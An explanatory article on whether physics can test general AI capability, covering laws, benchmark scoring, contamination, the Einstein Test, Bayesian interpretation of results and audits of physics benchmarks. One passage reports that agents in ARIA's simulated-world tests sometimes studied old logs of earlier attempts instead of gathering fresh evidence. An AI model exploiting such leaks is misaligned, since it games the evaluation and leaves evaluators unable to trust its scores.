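# Physics as a Test of General AI Capability: What Passing and Failing Show

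## What it means to master a law of physics

Researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems on physics because physicists already know the answers to many problems, and because a system that has learned a law should be able to apply it to situations absent from its training data. Some researchers also propose physics as a test of general capability, meaning the ability to do well across many unrelated kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. How much a pass or a failure shows depends on what the system had to do. "Mastering physics" can mean at least four things, and a system can manage one without the others.

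### What a law is

A physical law is a compact rule that covers cases nobody has observed. A statement can be true everywhere without being a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares two statements, that all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter and that all uranium spheres are. Both are presumably true, but the gold statement is true by accident, since nothing prevents a gold sphere that large. The uranium statement is arguably a law, or follows from one, because that much uranium would set off a chain reaction long before the sphere was complete. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, the laws are the statements that belong to the overall summary of the world that best balances simplicity and strength (how much the summary implies).

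Because laws apply beyond what has been observed, they support claims about things that never happen. The philosopher Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, gives the example that if the Sun had another planet, that planet's orbit would be an ellipse. Chen also points out that many different candidate laws can fit the same data, which is a problem for machines as much as for people. Philosophers disagree about whether laws govern the world or only describe it, but on Chen's view both camps need some further principle, such as a preference for simple laws, to choose among the candidates.

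### Four abilities and one planet

The first ability is applying a known law. Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to circle the Sun to its distance from it. *Kepler's third law*, a teaching page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, gives the formula as P² = R³, where P is the period in years and R is the mean distance in astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun). A planet at 4 units would take 8 years, because 4³ is 64 and the square root of 64 is 8. A textbook table, Macmillan's *Table 4-3*, lists P² and R³ for all eight planets, and the two columns agree to within one percent. None of these planets orbits at 4 units (Mars is at 1.52 and Jupiter at 5.20), so even this simple calculation goes beyond the observations in the table. Harder problems take more steps and more judgement about which law fits, but the solver still starts from laws that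 someone else found.

The second ability, prediction, starts from observations. Suppose an astronomer has a planet's position on each of the last hundred nights and wants tomorrow's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a study of neural networks that predict orbits, contrasts two ways to get it. The Keplerian way fits an ellipse to the run of past positions and continues along it. The Newtonian way needs only the two latest positions, which fix where the planet is and how fast it is moving, plus the pull of the Sun. For short time steps:

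next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The planet's acceleration points towards the Sun and has size GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and r the distance between them. For an undisturbed planet, the fitted ellipse and the Newtonian method give the same forecasts, so we can't tell from accurate forecasts alone which one a system uses. If the Sun's mass doubled overnight, the ellipse fitted to the past hundred nights would give wrong forecasts, while the Newtonian method would need only the new value of M.

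Researchers often describe this difference in terms of a world model, an internal representation of how a system's state changes that can be used to make predictions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of possible states and a mapping that assigns each input (here, a history of positions) to one of those states. Every output must then depend only on the state. For planets under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Two planets that reached the same state by different routes must have the same future, and a system that forecasts different futures for them lacks that world model, however good its average score. People make cruder predictions without any formula, expecting, for instance, that objects persist, fall and do not pass through each other. Psychologists and AI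 researchers call these everyday expectations intuitive physics.

The third ability is recovering a law from data, where the answer is the rule itself. The force can be worked out from the tracks, as the planet at 4 units shows. If its orbit is a circle, it travels 4 times as far as the Earth in 8 times the time, so it moves at half the Earth's speed. Acceleration in a circle is speed squared divided by radius, so the planet's acceleration is (1/4)/4, or 1/16, of the Earth's. The pull is one sixteenth as strong at four times the distance, which is an inverse-square law, and Kepler's third law gives the same result at any other distance.

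That derivation leaves out the hard part, which was knowing to compare acceleration with distance. Once someone has picked the variables, a computer can often find the law by symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Even then, the planets' tracks may not determine the whole law. Newton's full formula for the force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², contains the planet's own mass, but that mass cancels out of the equation for the planet's motion, as *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) shows. So if the planets barely pull on one another, tracking them around a single star won't reveal how the force depends on a planet's mass.

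So the learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for certain kinds of rule when several fit its data. Vafa and colleagues connect this to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states, loosely, that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function could have produced the data. An algorithm that generalises well from little evidence does so because its bias suits the world it is in. Physicists' preference for short formulas is one such bias. *From Kepler to Newton* considers weaker ones, such as temporal locality, the assumption that what happens next depends on the recent past.

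The fourth ability is inventing a new theory, and the standard example is Mercury's orbit. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, slowly shifts around it. Berche and Medina break down this movement in arcseconds (1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers observe an advance of about 5,600 arcseconds per century. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which moves the observer's frame of reference, accounts for 5,026. The pull of the other planets adds about 532, over half of it from Venus. That leaves roughly 43 arcseconds per century unexplained, a rate at which the orbit would take more than 8,000 years to turn one extra degree.

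The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the anomaly in 1859, at 38 arcseconds, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to about 43 in 1882. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, a review of the evidence for Einstein's theory, describes two kinds of explanation that were tried. Some astronomers looked for unseen matter near the Sun, including a planet they called Vulcan, but nobody found it. The search was sensible because Le Verrier had earlier explained the irregular motion of Uranus by calculating the position of an unknown planet, and Johann Galle had found Neptune within one degree of it.

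Other astronomers adjusted the law. If the force falls off as 1/r^(2+δ) instead of 1/r², a nearly circular orbit turns by about πδ radians on each circuit. Mercury makes about 415 circuits per century, so δ = 0.00000016 yields the missing 43 arcseconds. Berche and Medina credit this repair to the astronomer Asaph Hall and note that the same exponent spoiled the results for other planets. The Moon makes over 1,300 circuits per century, so Hall's exponent would turn its orbit by about an extra 140 arcseconds. *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis*, a cosmology paper that discusses the episode, reports that accurate lunar observations ruled out such a change. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's force with the curvature of space and time, gave 43 arcseconds in 1915 and had no exponent to adjust.

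Uranus and Mercury both deviated slightly from the orbits predicted by Newtonian calculation. An undiscovered planet, Neptune, explained the deviation of Uranus, but explaining Mercury's required a new theory, general relativity. The size of the mismatch didn't indicate which was needed. Le Verrier applied Newton's law well enough to calculate Neptune's position, yet he also attributed Mercury's deviation to an unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Recognizing when a law needs replacing is a separate ability, and it is the target of the Einstein Test, a proposal to give an AI only the knowledge that preceded a scientific breakthrough and see whether it makes the breakthrough itself.

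### The systems under test

Four kinds of AI system appear in this debate, and they learn from very different material.

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. That writing includes Kepler's third law in prose, worked exercises and program code. The model answers questions in words and symbols, and many current models also accept images.

An agent is a language model that runs inside software (a harness) that lets it use tools such as code, files and web search. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses. An agent can write a program to compute an orbit, so its score depends on both the model and the tools, and a different harness can change it.

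A video generator is trained mainly on footage and usually works from a written description or a few opening frames. It may show a ball falling convincingly without having to state how fast the ball falls.

The last group consists of networks trained on only one kind of scientific data. The orbit predictor that Vafa and colleagues built is a clear example. They simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the positions of the planets and suns into sequences of numbers, and trained a transformer (the network design behind most language models) to predict the next number. It has 109 million parameters (the values adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. This group also includes models of weather and molecules.

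A result about one kind of system may not hold for another, so it has to be tested there. The orbit predictor cannot take the question "how long is the year at 4 astronomical units?" as input, and a language model that answers "8" may be unable to continue a track of raw coordinates accurately. If the orbit predictor turns out not to have learned Newton's law, that is evidence about what a transformer learns from next-step prediction on orbital data. It might be relevant to language models, which share the design and the training method, but their training data also includes written explanations of Newton's law.

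### How researchers score a test

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The simplest kind contains closed-ended problems, each with one definite answer that a grader can check against a reference. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) examines six such physics benchmarks. On all six, a response may take any route to the answer, and any equivalent form of the answer should count, so "8 years" and "2,922 days" should earn the same mark. The score therefore depends on the system, on whether the reference answer is right, and on whether the grader recognises equivalent answers.

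In an open-ended task, the system must choose its own method, and sometimes its own question, so a single reference answer isn't enough to grade it. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such tasks, drawn from physicists' own research projects. The agent gets a brief like the one a senior scientist might give at the start of a project, and it must return numerical results and a written paper. A test script checks the numbers, then a second AI agent grades the paper and the record of the work against a rubric that the physicist wrote. The score is zero if the agent fails the numerical check or any rubric item marked as a blocker. The remaining items earn 0, 1 or 2 points each, with weights from 1 to 10, and the final score is the weighted total as a percentage of the maximum. This is much closer to how scientists judge each other, but the score depends partly on an AI's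 judgment, so *FrontierPhysics* also compares the AI's grades with those of human experts.

Systems like these can give different answers to the same question on different attempts, so researchers usually run each problem several times. They then report one of two numbers. Mean@k is the share of attempts that are correct, averaged over k attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the system solves in at least one of k attempts. (With k equal to 1 they coincide, and pass@1 is a common name for the average success rate on a single try.)

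Mean@4 and pass@4 can differ widely. Suppose two systems attempt a benchmark of 100 problems. The first solves the same 50 problems every time and never solves the others, so its mean@4 and pass@4 are both 50 percent. The second has an even chance of solving each problem on every attempt. Its mean@4 is also about 50 percent, but it fails all four attempts at a problem only once in 16, so its pass@4 is about 94 percent. Someone who sees only that pass@4 will think the second system has nearly finished the benchmark, yet it gets all four attempts right on only about 6 problems, compared with 50 for the first system.

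A model "can solve" a problem if at least one of k attempts succeeds, which pass@k measures, whereas "reliably solves" describes how often a single attempt succeeds. On one set of expert-written problems, Ansari and colleagues found a gap of almost 13 percentage points between the two measures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Which measure matters depends on whether anyone can easily recognise a right answer. A physicist looking for a formula can discard three bad candidates and keep the fourth if a quick simulation exposes the bad ones, but pass@4 doesn't help an engineer who acts on the first answer.

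Neither number separates reasoning from memory. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. Ansari and colleagues point out that benchmarks built from public exercises and examinations can be contaminated, and they put more weight on problems that experts wrote from scratch. The 8-year planet would make a poor test item because the exercise is common in introductory astronomy. A better item would change the law. In an invented universe where gravity falls off with the cube of distance, and a planet at 1 unit still takes a year to orbit, a circular orbit at 4 units takes 16 years. A system that answers 8 has probably used the familiar formula.

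A test case is out of distribution if it is unlike the cases in the system's training data, for example faster, heavier or in a new combination. Success on such cases is better evidence that the system has learned a law than success on familiar ones, because a law should hold even where there are no examples to copy. But it can be hard to tell which cases are unfamiliar. Vafa and colleagues simulated their own training data, so they can state exactly which orbits their network was trained on. Outsiders seldom know what a large commercial language model was trained on, and a problem that looks new to its author may closely resemble one in the training data.

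## The case for physics as a test of general capability, and the case against

The surest way to rule out contamination is to ask for something that isn't in the training data. Some researchers would withhold a famous discovery from an AI system and ask the system to rediscover it. Others would set a problem that nobody has solved. Both kinds of test are meant to show whether a system can invent new theories, and some of their proposers would accept a pass as proof of general capability.

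### The Einstein Test and its relatives

David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld proposed the Einstein Test in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. The developers first give a testing team the system's architecture, specification and training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough that is new to the system and collects all the knowledge that came before it, and nothing later. For special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time for observers in steady motion, the collection would stop just before 1905. The system may train on this material and consult it during the test, but gets no other outside knowledge.

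Next, the testing team directs the system to the problems that troubled scientists of the period, such as the behaviour of light, and tries not to reveal which facts later turned out to matter. Experts serve as the system's research assistants. If it requests the result of an experiment that was feasible at the time, they supply the data. If the experiment was not feasible, they tell it so, and the system may design another, which the experts must have someone carry out. The run ends when the system reports success, keeps giving a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

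The five proposers leave others to set the time limits, choose the experts and decide the number of breakthroughs. They present the test as a measure of whether AI can produce transformative science, in biology as well as physics, and don't claim that passing it would establish general capability.

At a summit in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive abilities humans can", according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he added. By May he had an earlier cutoff in mind. In the version described in Mentat's *The Einstein test*, the system learns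 only physics from before 1905, receives the puzzling experimental results of the time and has to invent special relativity. Hassabis said that current systems "clearly can't" do this. A hobbyist has already tried the test.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chose an unsolved problem. Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* describes a talk in Berlin on 24 September 2025 at which the host surprised Altman by connecting him with the physicist David Deutsch in Oxford. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it...* quotes Altman as saying the model "could tell you its story of how it did it", including why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

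Deutsch thinks the story behind a solution matters at least as much as the solution. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations". He sees science as noticing a problem, guessing at explanations and criticizing them, rather than extracting theories from data. This view makes Altman's test harder to mark, because a language model can write a plausible account of its motives whether or not the account is true. An examiner would therefore want the full record of the work too.

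### Why physics

Some of the appeal of these tests comes from dissatisfaction with exams. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf complains that the best-known AI benchmarks consist of very hard questions with definite answers. He excelled at such questions as a student, then found he was a mediocre researcher because he struggled to doubt what he had learned. Wolf thinks that breakthroughs come from people who ask whether everyone is wrong, and that a test with an answer key can't detect this skill.

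Physics has discoveries of that sort, and they are unusually easy to check. The field equations of general relativity fit on one line, so experts can compare a candidate's theory with Einstein's. The equations also predict effects that nobody had observed in 1915. One is that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate, and Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues looked for this during an eclipse in 1919. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models, gives such a prediction more weight than the 43-arcsecond discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. Nobody could have read the bending of starlight off a table of past planetary positions. A system that correctly predicts a new kind of measurement has probably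 found more than a pattern in its data.

The same compactness may limit what a pass shows about other subjects. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that physical laws can be short because what happens at one scale often depends little on the details of another. An astronomer can compute a planet's orbit without knowing anything about its atoms. In much of chemistry, biology and the physics of solids, the scales do not separate in this way, and there may be no short law to find. A system that is good at finding short laws could therefore do well in fundamental physics and have no comparable advantage elsewhere.

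### Passing without general capability

A specialist system might also pass. Windows Central raises this about Altman's proposal, noting that a model that worked out quantum gravity need not be a master of anything else. Narrow systems have been recovering known laws for years, and *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a special-purpose one that arrived at theories consistent with textbooks. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles for testing AI, distinguishes having many abilities from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to acquire new ones. If engineers who already know the answer build a machine to find it, the machine has the ability, but the engineers did much of the learning.

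The Einstein Test makes it somewhat harder to prepare a system for a particular discovery, because the committee picks the breakthrough after the developers have handed over their system, and it might pick one outside physics, such as evolution. Hassabis and Altman named their targets in public, so a developer could prepare for them. Several passes in unrelated sciences would be much better evidence of breadth than a single pass.

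Leaks are harder to prevent. The committee has to exclude every trace of later knowledge from an enormous collection of text. Its members also know what was discovered later, so they might include one obscure experiment that turned out to matter and omit a hundred others. The network's design can also contain part of the answer. Shalyt and colleagues mention methods that build the symmetries of space and time into a network's structure, and such a network would contain part of special relativity before any training. This is a good reason for the testers to inspect the architecture first.

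Capable systems also look for leaks themselves. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, ran tests in which agents had to discover the rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes studied earlier attempts instead of collecting fresh evidence. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to prevent recitation by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary. This makes the answer harder to look up, but the puzzle's writer still decides which facts the solver sees.

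An unsolved problem avoids the leak because nobody has the answer, but that also leaves the examiner with nothing to check a response against. The Science 2.0 essay points out that physicists already have elaborate frameworks for quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, and that no experiment has shown which is right. An AI could add another, perhaps a better one, but testing it would still require data that nobody has collected.

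In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity after extensive work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which processed about 400 million tokens (small chunks of text) for the project. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the paper deals with empty space, claims finite answers where calculations normally produce infinities, and reproduces the known formula for the entropy of a black hole. Altman praised the persistence behind it, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory withstands scrutiny, it won't match the case Altman described to Deutsch, because a physicist worked on it throughout.

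### How much data a discovery needs

A system might also fail because the law can't be inferred from the evidence it has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has suggested that very little evidence could be enough. In his story *That Alien Message*, he wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

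titotal, a blogger and computational physicist who quotes the passage, replies that a few frames cannot single out even Newton's law. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart. Newton's formula gives a pull between them of under three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. In ten seconds the pull would move an apple by roughly a nanometre. (titotal's own figure is a tenth of that, because of a slip in dividing by the mass, but no webcam could see either distance.) What the camera does record is two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract.

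The frames also fit many other laws. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Even if masses do attract, the force might fall off with the cube of distance, and only measurements at different distances could exclude that. Henry Cavendish used a 160-kilogram weight, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind to measure the attraction between metal balls, and a video of fruit would not include such an experiment by chance. titotal adds that the apple and the grass pictured in the post are computer graphics, whose code contains no theory of gravity.

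Part of the disagreement is over wording. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would have good reason to think general relativity likely, and concedes that it might write down the equations while playing with mathematics. Yudkowsky's claim is easier to defend if it concerns only what the superintelligence could imagine. To pass a test, though, a system has to select the theory as well as imagine it, and titotal seems right that selection needs suitable observations. The research assistants in the Einstein Test matter because they let a system request experiments to rule out rival theories, which it may not be able to do with only a fixed set of old papers.

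### The leap to new principles

Einstein didn't have much data. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concludes from this in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models lack something Einstein needed. He divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case to work out the result, induction finds a rule that fits many cases and results, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but that current language models cannot make the abductive leaps that produce new axioms.

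General relativity is Zahavy's only detailed example. Experimenters had shown that a body's resistance to being pushed matches its response to gravity to one part in a billion, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly in Newton's laws. A learning system improves by reducing the errors in its predictions, so errors this small would have given it no reason to replace Newton's account of space and time. He expects it would have patched Newton's theory with something like the unseen planet Vulcan.

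Einstein imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at the same moment, whatever they are made of, just as if they had fallen. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same, which physicists now call the equivalence principle. Zahavy believes that this step depended on imagined bodily sensation, and that a model cannot get this from text. He hopes that interactive simulations such as Google DeepMind's Genie, in which an AI can act and watch what happens, will supply what text lacks.

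The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* highlights Zahavy's concession that language models can manage ordinary abduction, the kind a doctor uses to choose among known diseases. He also thinks a model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It might even avoid a mistake that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann made in 1913, when they came close to the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations failed to give Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took about two years to sort this out.

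The history doesn't fully support the conclusion. Zahavy himself says Einstein knew in 1915 that his earlier equations gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, so a prediction error did help steer the final stage. Zahavy also grants that an AI could notice the clash between Maxwell's equations, in which the speed of light is constant, and Newton's absolute time. Such a contradiction can start a search for a new theory even when every prediction is accurate, and a system can find it by reading. Experiments are needed to show whether a language model could then choose the right new axiom, because one discovery and Einstein's recollections of how it felt can't rule it out.

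If Zahavy is right about where the difficulty lies, both of Hassabis's cutoffs leave part of the leap in the training data. Einstein published his idea about acceleration and gravity in 1907, so a system that had read physics up to 1911 could look it up, although it would still have to introduce curved geometry and find the field equations. The literature before 1905 already contained the formula relating the times of two moving observers. Henri Poincaré called the new time variable "fictitious", and Einstein's radical step was to treat it as time itself. An examiner who compared only equations might not be able to tell whether a system had taken that step.

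Shalyt and colleagues review AI's contributions to physics and sort discoveries into new solutions or capabilities, new laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. They find no AI discovery in the last group. People began by predicting patterns, as in Mayan astronomy, which forecast events in the sky without mathematical laws. Then came formulas that fitted the data, like Kepler's, and later theories built on principles, like Newton's and Einstein's. The best-known AI systems have moved in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON (1977) searched for explicit equations, while the recent successes, AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, are networks that predict very well but do not produce equations.

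They attribute the reversal to what people have chosen to build, not to a law, and they note that the human history is untidy too: Kepler thought he was explaining the planets, and Maxwell reached his equations using imaginary vortices that he later discarded. Some of their own examples don't fit the trend, since language models helped find explicit formulas for particle collisions in 2026. So the pattern is better evidence about the field's priorities than about what AI systems can do.

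Shalyt and colleagues also don't think that AI lacks creativity. Their counterexamples include Move 37, the unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, and an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Wolf had already dismissed Move 37 as an excellent answer to a question set by the rules of Go, and the disproof could likewise be called an answer to a question set by Erdős. Shalyt and colleagues think the bottleneck is judgement, the sense of which strange idea deserves years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that choice, so models have little to learn from.

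They also consider the case where AI systems can rediscover relativity, or find simple laws in artificial worlds, but still produce nothing comparable about the real world. The obstacle might then lie in physics, because the remaining laws could be too complex or too hard to test. In that case, we would learn little about an AI system from its failure at quantum gravity.

### What a pass or a failure should change

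The Einstein Test sets a bar above almost every human. Nearly everyone who can hold a job, raise a child and learn a language would fail to invent general relativity, and so would nearly every physicist. That is a strong objection to treating failure as disqualifying. It doesn't touch Hassabis's wording, which says only what should follow from success. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference precise:

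P(capable | result) = P(result | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(result)

The left side is the probability that a system is generally capable, given its test result. The numbers that follow are made up for illustration. Suppose we start out 30 percent confident that a system is generally capable. Suppose also that a capable system would fail a very hard test 95 percent of the time and an incapable one 99.9 percent of the time.

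Of 10,000 such systems, 3,000 would be capable and 7,000 would not. On the very hard test, 2,850 capable systems and 6,993 incapable ones would fail. Capable systems would make up 29 percent of the failures, so a failure lowers our estimate that a system is capable by only one point, from 30 percent to 29. The remaining 150 capable systems and 7 incapable ones would pass, so a pass raises the estimate from 30 percent to about 96.

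The same systems could also take an elementary test, such as predicting which way a dropped ball will go. If capable systems fail it 2 percent of the time and incapable ones 50 percent, then 60 capable systems and 3,500 incapable ones fail. A failure therefore lowers the estimated chance that a system is capable from 30 percent to under 2 percent. A pass raises it only to about 46 percent, because half of the incapable systems pass too. Failing an easy test is thus more informative than passing one, and the reverse is true of hard tests.

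These results depend heavily on the assumed rates. The 96 percent figure assumes that an incapable system passes the hard test only once in a thousand tries, and leaks and specialist systems both make false passes more common. If the rate were one in a hundred, a pass would raise the estimate to 68 percent. At one in twenty, incapable systems would pass as often as capable ones, and the result would not change the estimate.

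The weak point of the elementary test is the assumption that capable systems fail it only 2 percent of the time. That figure holds only if recorded failures are real, but The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that when physicists rechecked 250 answers that benchmarks had marked wrong, only 12 contained physics errors by the model. The figure is also based on experience with people, among whom anyone who can do advanced physics can also say where a ball will land. AI systems can be far more uneven. If capable systems failed the elementary test 20 percent of the time, a failure would lower the estimate to about 15 percent, which is still a large drop but leaves real doubt. Ten failures on nearly identical questions also shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence, since a single blind spot could cause them all.

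The calculation also treats general capability as something a system either has or lacks, so the right rates depend on the definition. Hassabis's definition requires every human cognitive ability, so it excludes a system that really cannot predict where a dropped ball will go. The same system might qualify under a looser definition, such as doing well across many unrelated kinds of task.

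## Written physics problems with a known answer

Most scores that people quote in arguments about AI and physics come from written problems with one correct answer. These mainly test the first of the four abilities, applying known laws, and are the easiest to mark. In 2025 the best systems failed almost all of the hardest problems. By autumn 2026 they were solving most of them, and physicists who checked the apparent failures attributed far more of them to faults in the tests than to mistakes by the systems.

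### From student exercises to research problems

The easier benchmarks reuse material meant for students. UGPhysics consists of undergraduate exercises, with 5,520 in its English, text-only part. PHYBench has 500 problems, ranging from high-school to physics-olympiad level. HiPhO uses recent high-school olympiads and compares models with human contestants. PRISM-Physics has 1,401 problems, some considerably more advanced.

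Written physics problems with known answers are easy to collect, but they come from public sources, so a model may have seen them in training. Some benchmarks use a rule-based program to check whether a model's formula is equivalent to the reference answer, and others use a second language model.

CritPt, short for "Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test", was an attempt to avoid the contamination problem. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, recruited more than 50 physicists to write 71 research-style "challenges", each comparable to a warm-up exercise for a junior graduate student. The challenges took an average of over 40 hours of expert work each. Most modify a published result, apply a known method to a particular system, or ask for a step a paper left out. The answers do not appear in any publication, and the team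 keeps 70 of the 71 private.

The one public challenge is about errors in a quantum computer. An operation on two quantum bits goes wrong with probability p, and one of 15 equally likely errors then occurs. In the first warm-up question, two such operations each prepare an entangled pair. Three of the 15 errors leave a pair unchanged, so each operation damages its pair with probability 12p/15, and both pairs come out right with probability (1 − 12p/15)². If p is one percent, that is about 98.4 percent. The full challenge has five operations and discards runs in which a check detects an error. Its answer is one minus a ratio of two polynomials with terms up to p⁵, which would be very hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-5 got the warm-up question right in all five attempts and the full challenge in none, but it solved the full challenge four times out of five when it could run code.

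Marking is automatic. The model solves the problem in its own way, then copies its final answer into a code template. A program compares numbers within a tolerance the expert set, checks formulas with computer algebra and runs any code on test cases. If an answer has several parts, all of them must match. Developers may submit only complete sets of 70 answers, at most ten times a day, and they see only the overall accuracy. These restrictions make it very hard to work out the answers by trial and error, and also hard for an outsider to notice a wrong reference answer.

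### CritPt scores since 2025

When Zhu and colleagues tested models from 2025 without tools, GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 5.7 percent over five attempts at each challenge. No other model exceeded 2 percent. GPT-5 reached 10.6 percent with a code interpreter and 12.6 percent when web search was added, a small gain that suggests the answers were hard to look up. Zhu and colleagues concluded that language models were far from solving research problems at a junior researcher's level, and thought a benchmark like theirs might remain difficult for new generations of models for a substantial time.

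Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.1 percent on CritPt in November 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 32.3 percent in 2026. After that, scores barely moved. AnotherWrapper's *CritPt* (2026), a third-party leaderboard, listed the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 31.7 percent in October. The test has 70 challenges with five attempts at each, so the gap between Astra and Sol is two correct answers out of 350. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* with 35.7 percent. Artificial Analysis is an evaluation company that runs the test independently.

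Several strong models got stuck at scores of about a third, and they may have reached a real limit of ability. But the scores would also level off if correct answers to many of the other questions earned no marks.

### The Yale audit

Physicists who used these models in their work had a much better opinion of them than the benchmarks suggested. To explain the difference, Ansari and colleagues, mostly at Yale, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six benchmarks: UGPhysics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, CritPt, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (a large set of expert-written academic questions) and CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. They used only problems that can be stated in text.

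Physicists then sorted the apparent errors by cause. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question. A grader error is a right answer that the grading program rejected. A benchmark error is a fault in the test, such as a wrong reference answer or a missing assumption.

In four of the benchmarks, the auditors ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions and reviewed the 250 answers that the original graders had rejected. They attributed 143 of the rejections to benchmark errors, 95 to grader errors and 12 to model errors. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, they didn't have the original graders' marks for each question, so they reviewed every question they had selected and found another 51 benchmark errors and 7 model errors. Across all six benchmarks, 19 of the 308 errors were the model's.

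| Benchmark | Questions before → after | GPT-5.6 Sol's score before → after (%) | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics (sample) | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench (sample) | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics (sample) | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
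| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

The scores are averages over four attempts, except that CritPt's earlier figure is Artificial Analysis' average over five.

A problem from PHYBench shows how a grader can go wrong. Three identical balls, each of weight P, touch one another on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top, and the solver must find the tension T in the rope. Each lower ball supports a third of the top ball's weight. Because the four centres form a regular tetrahedron, the top ball also pushes each lower ball outwards with a force of P/(3√2). The rope pulls on each ball in two directions 60 degrees apart, and the two pulls combine to √3 T inwards. Setting the inward and outward forces equal gives

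T = P/(3√6)

GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). The reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same expression with the numerator and denominator multiplied by √6. PHYBench's grader, which scores a formula by how much editing it would take to match the reference, gave the answer zero.

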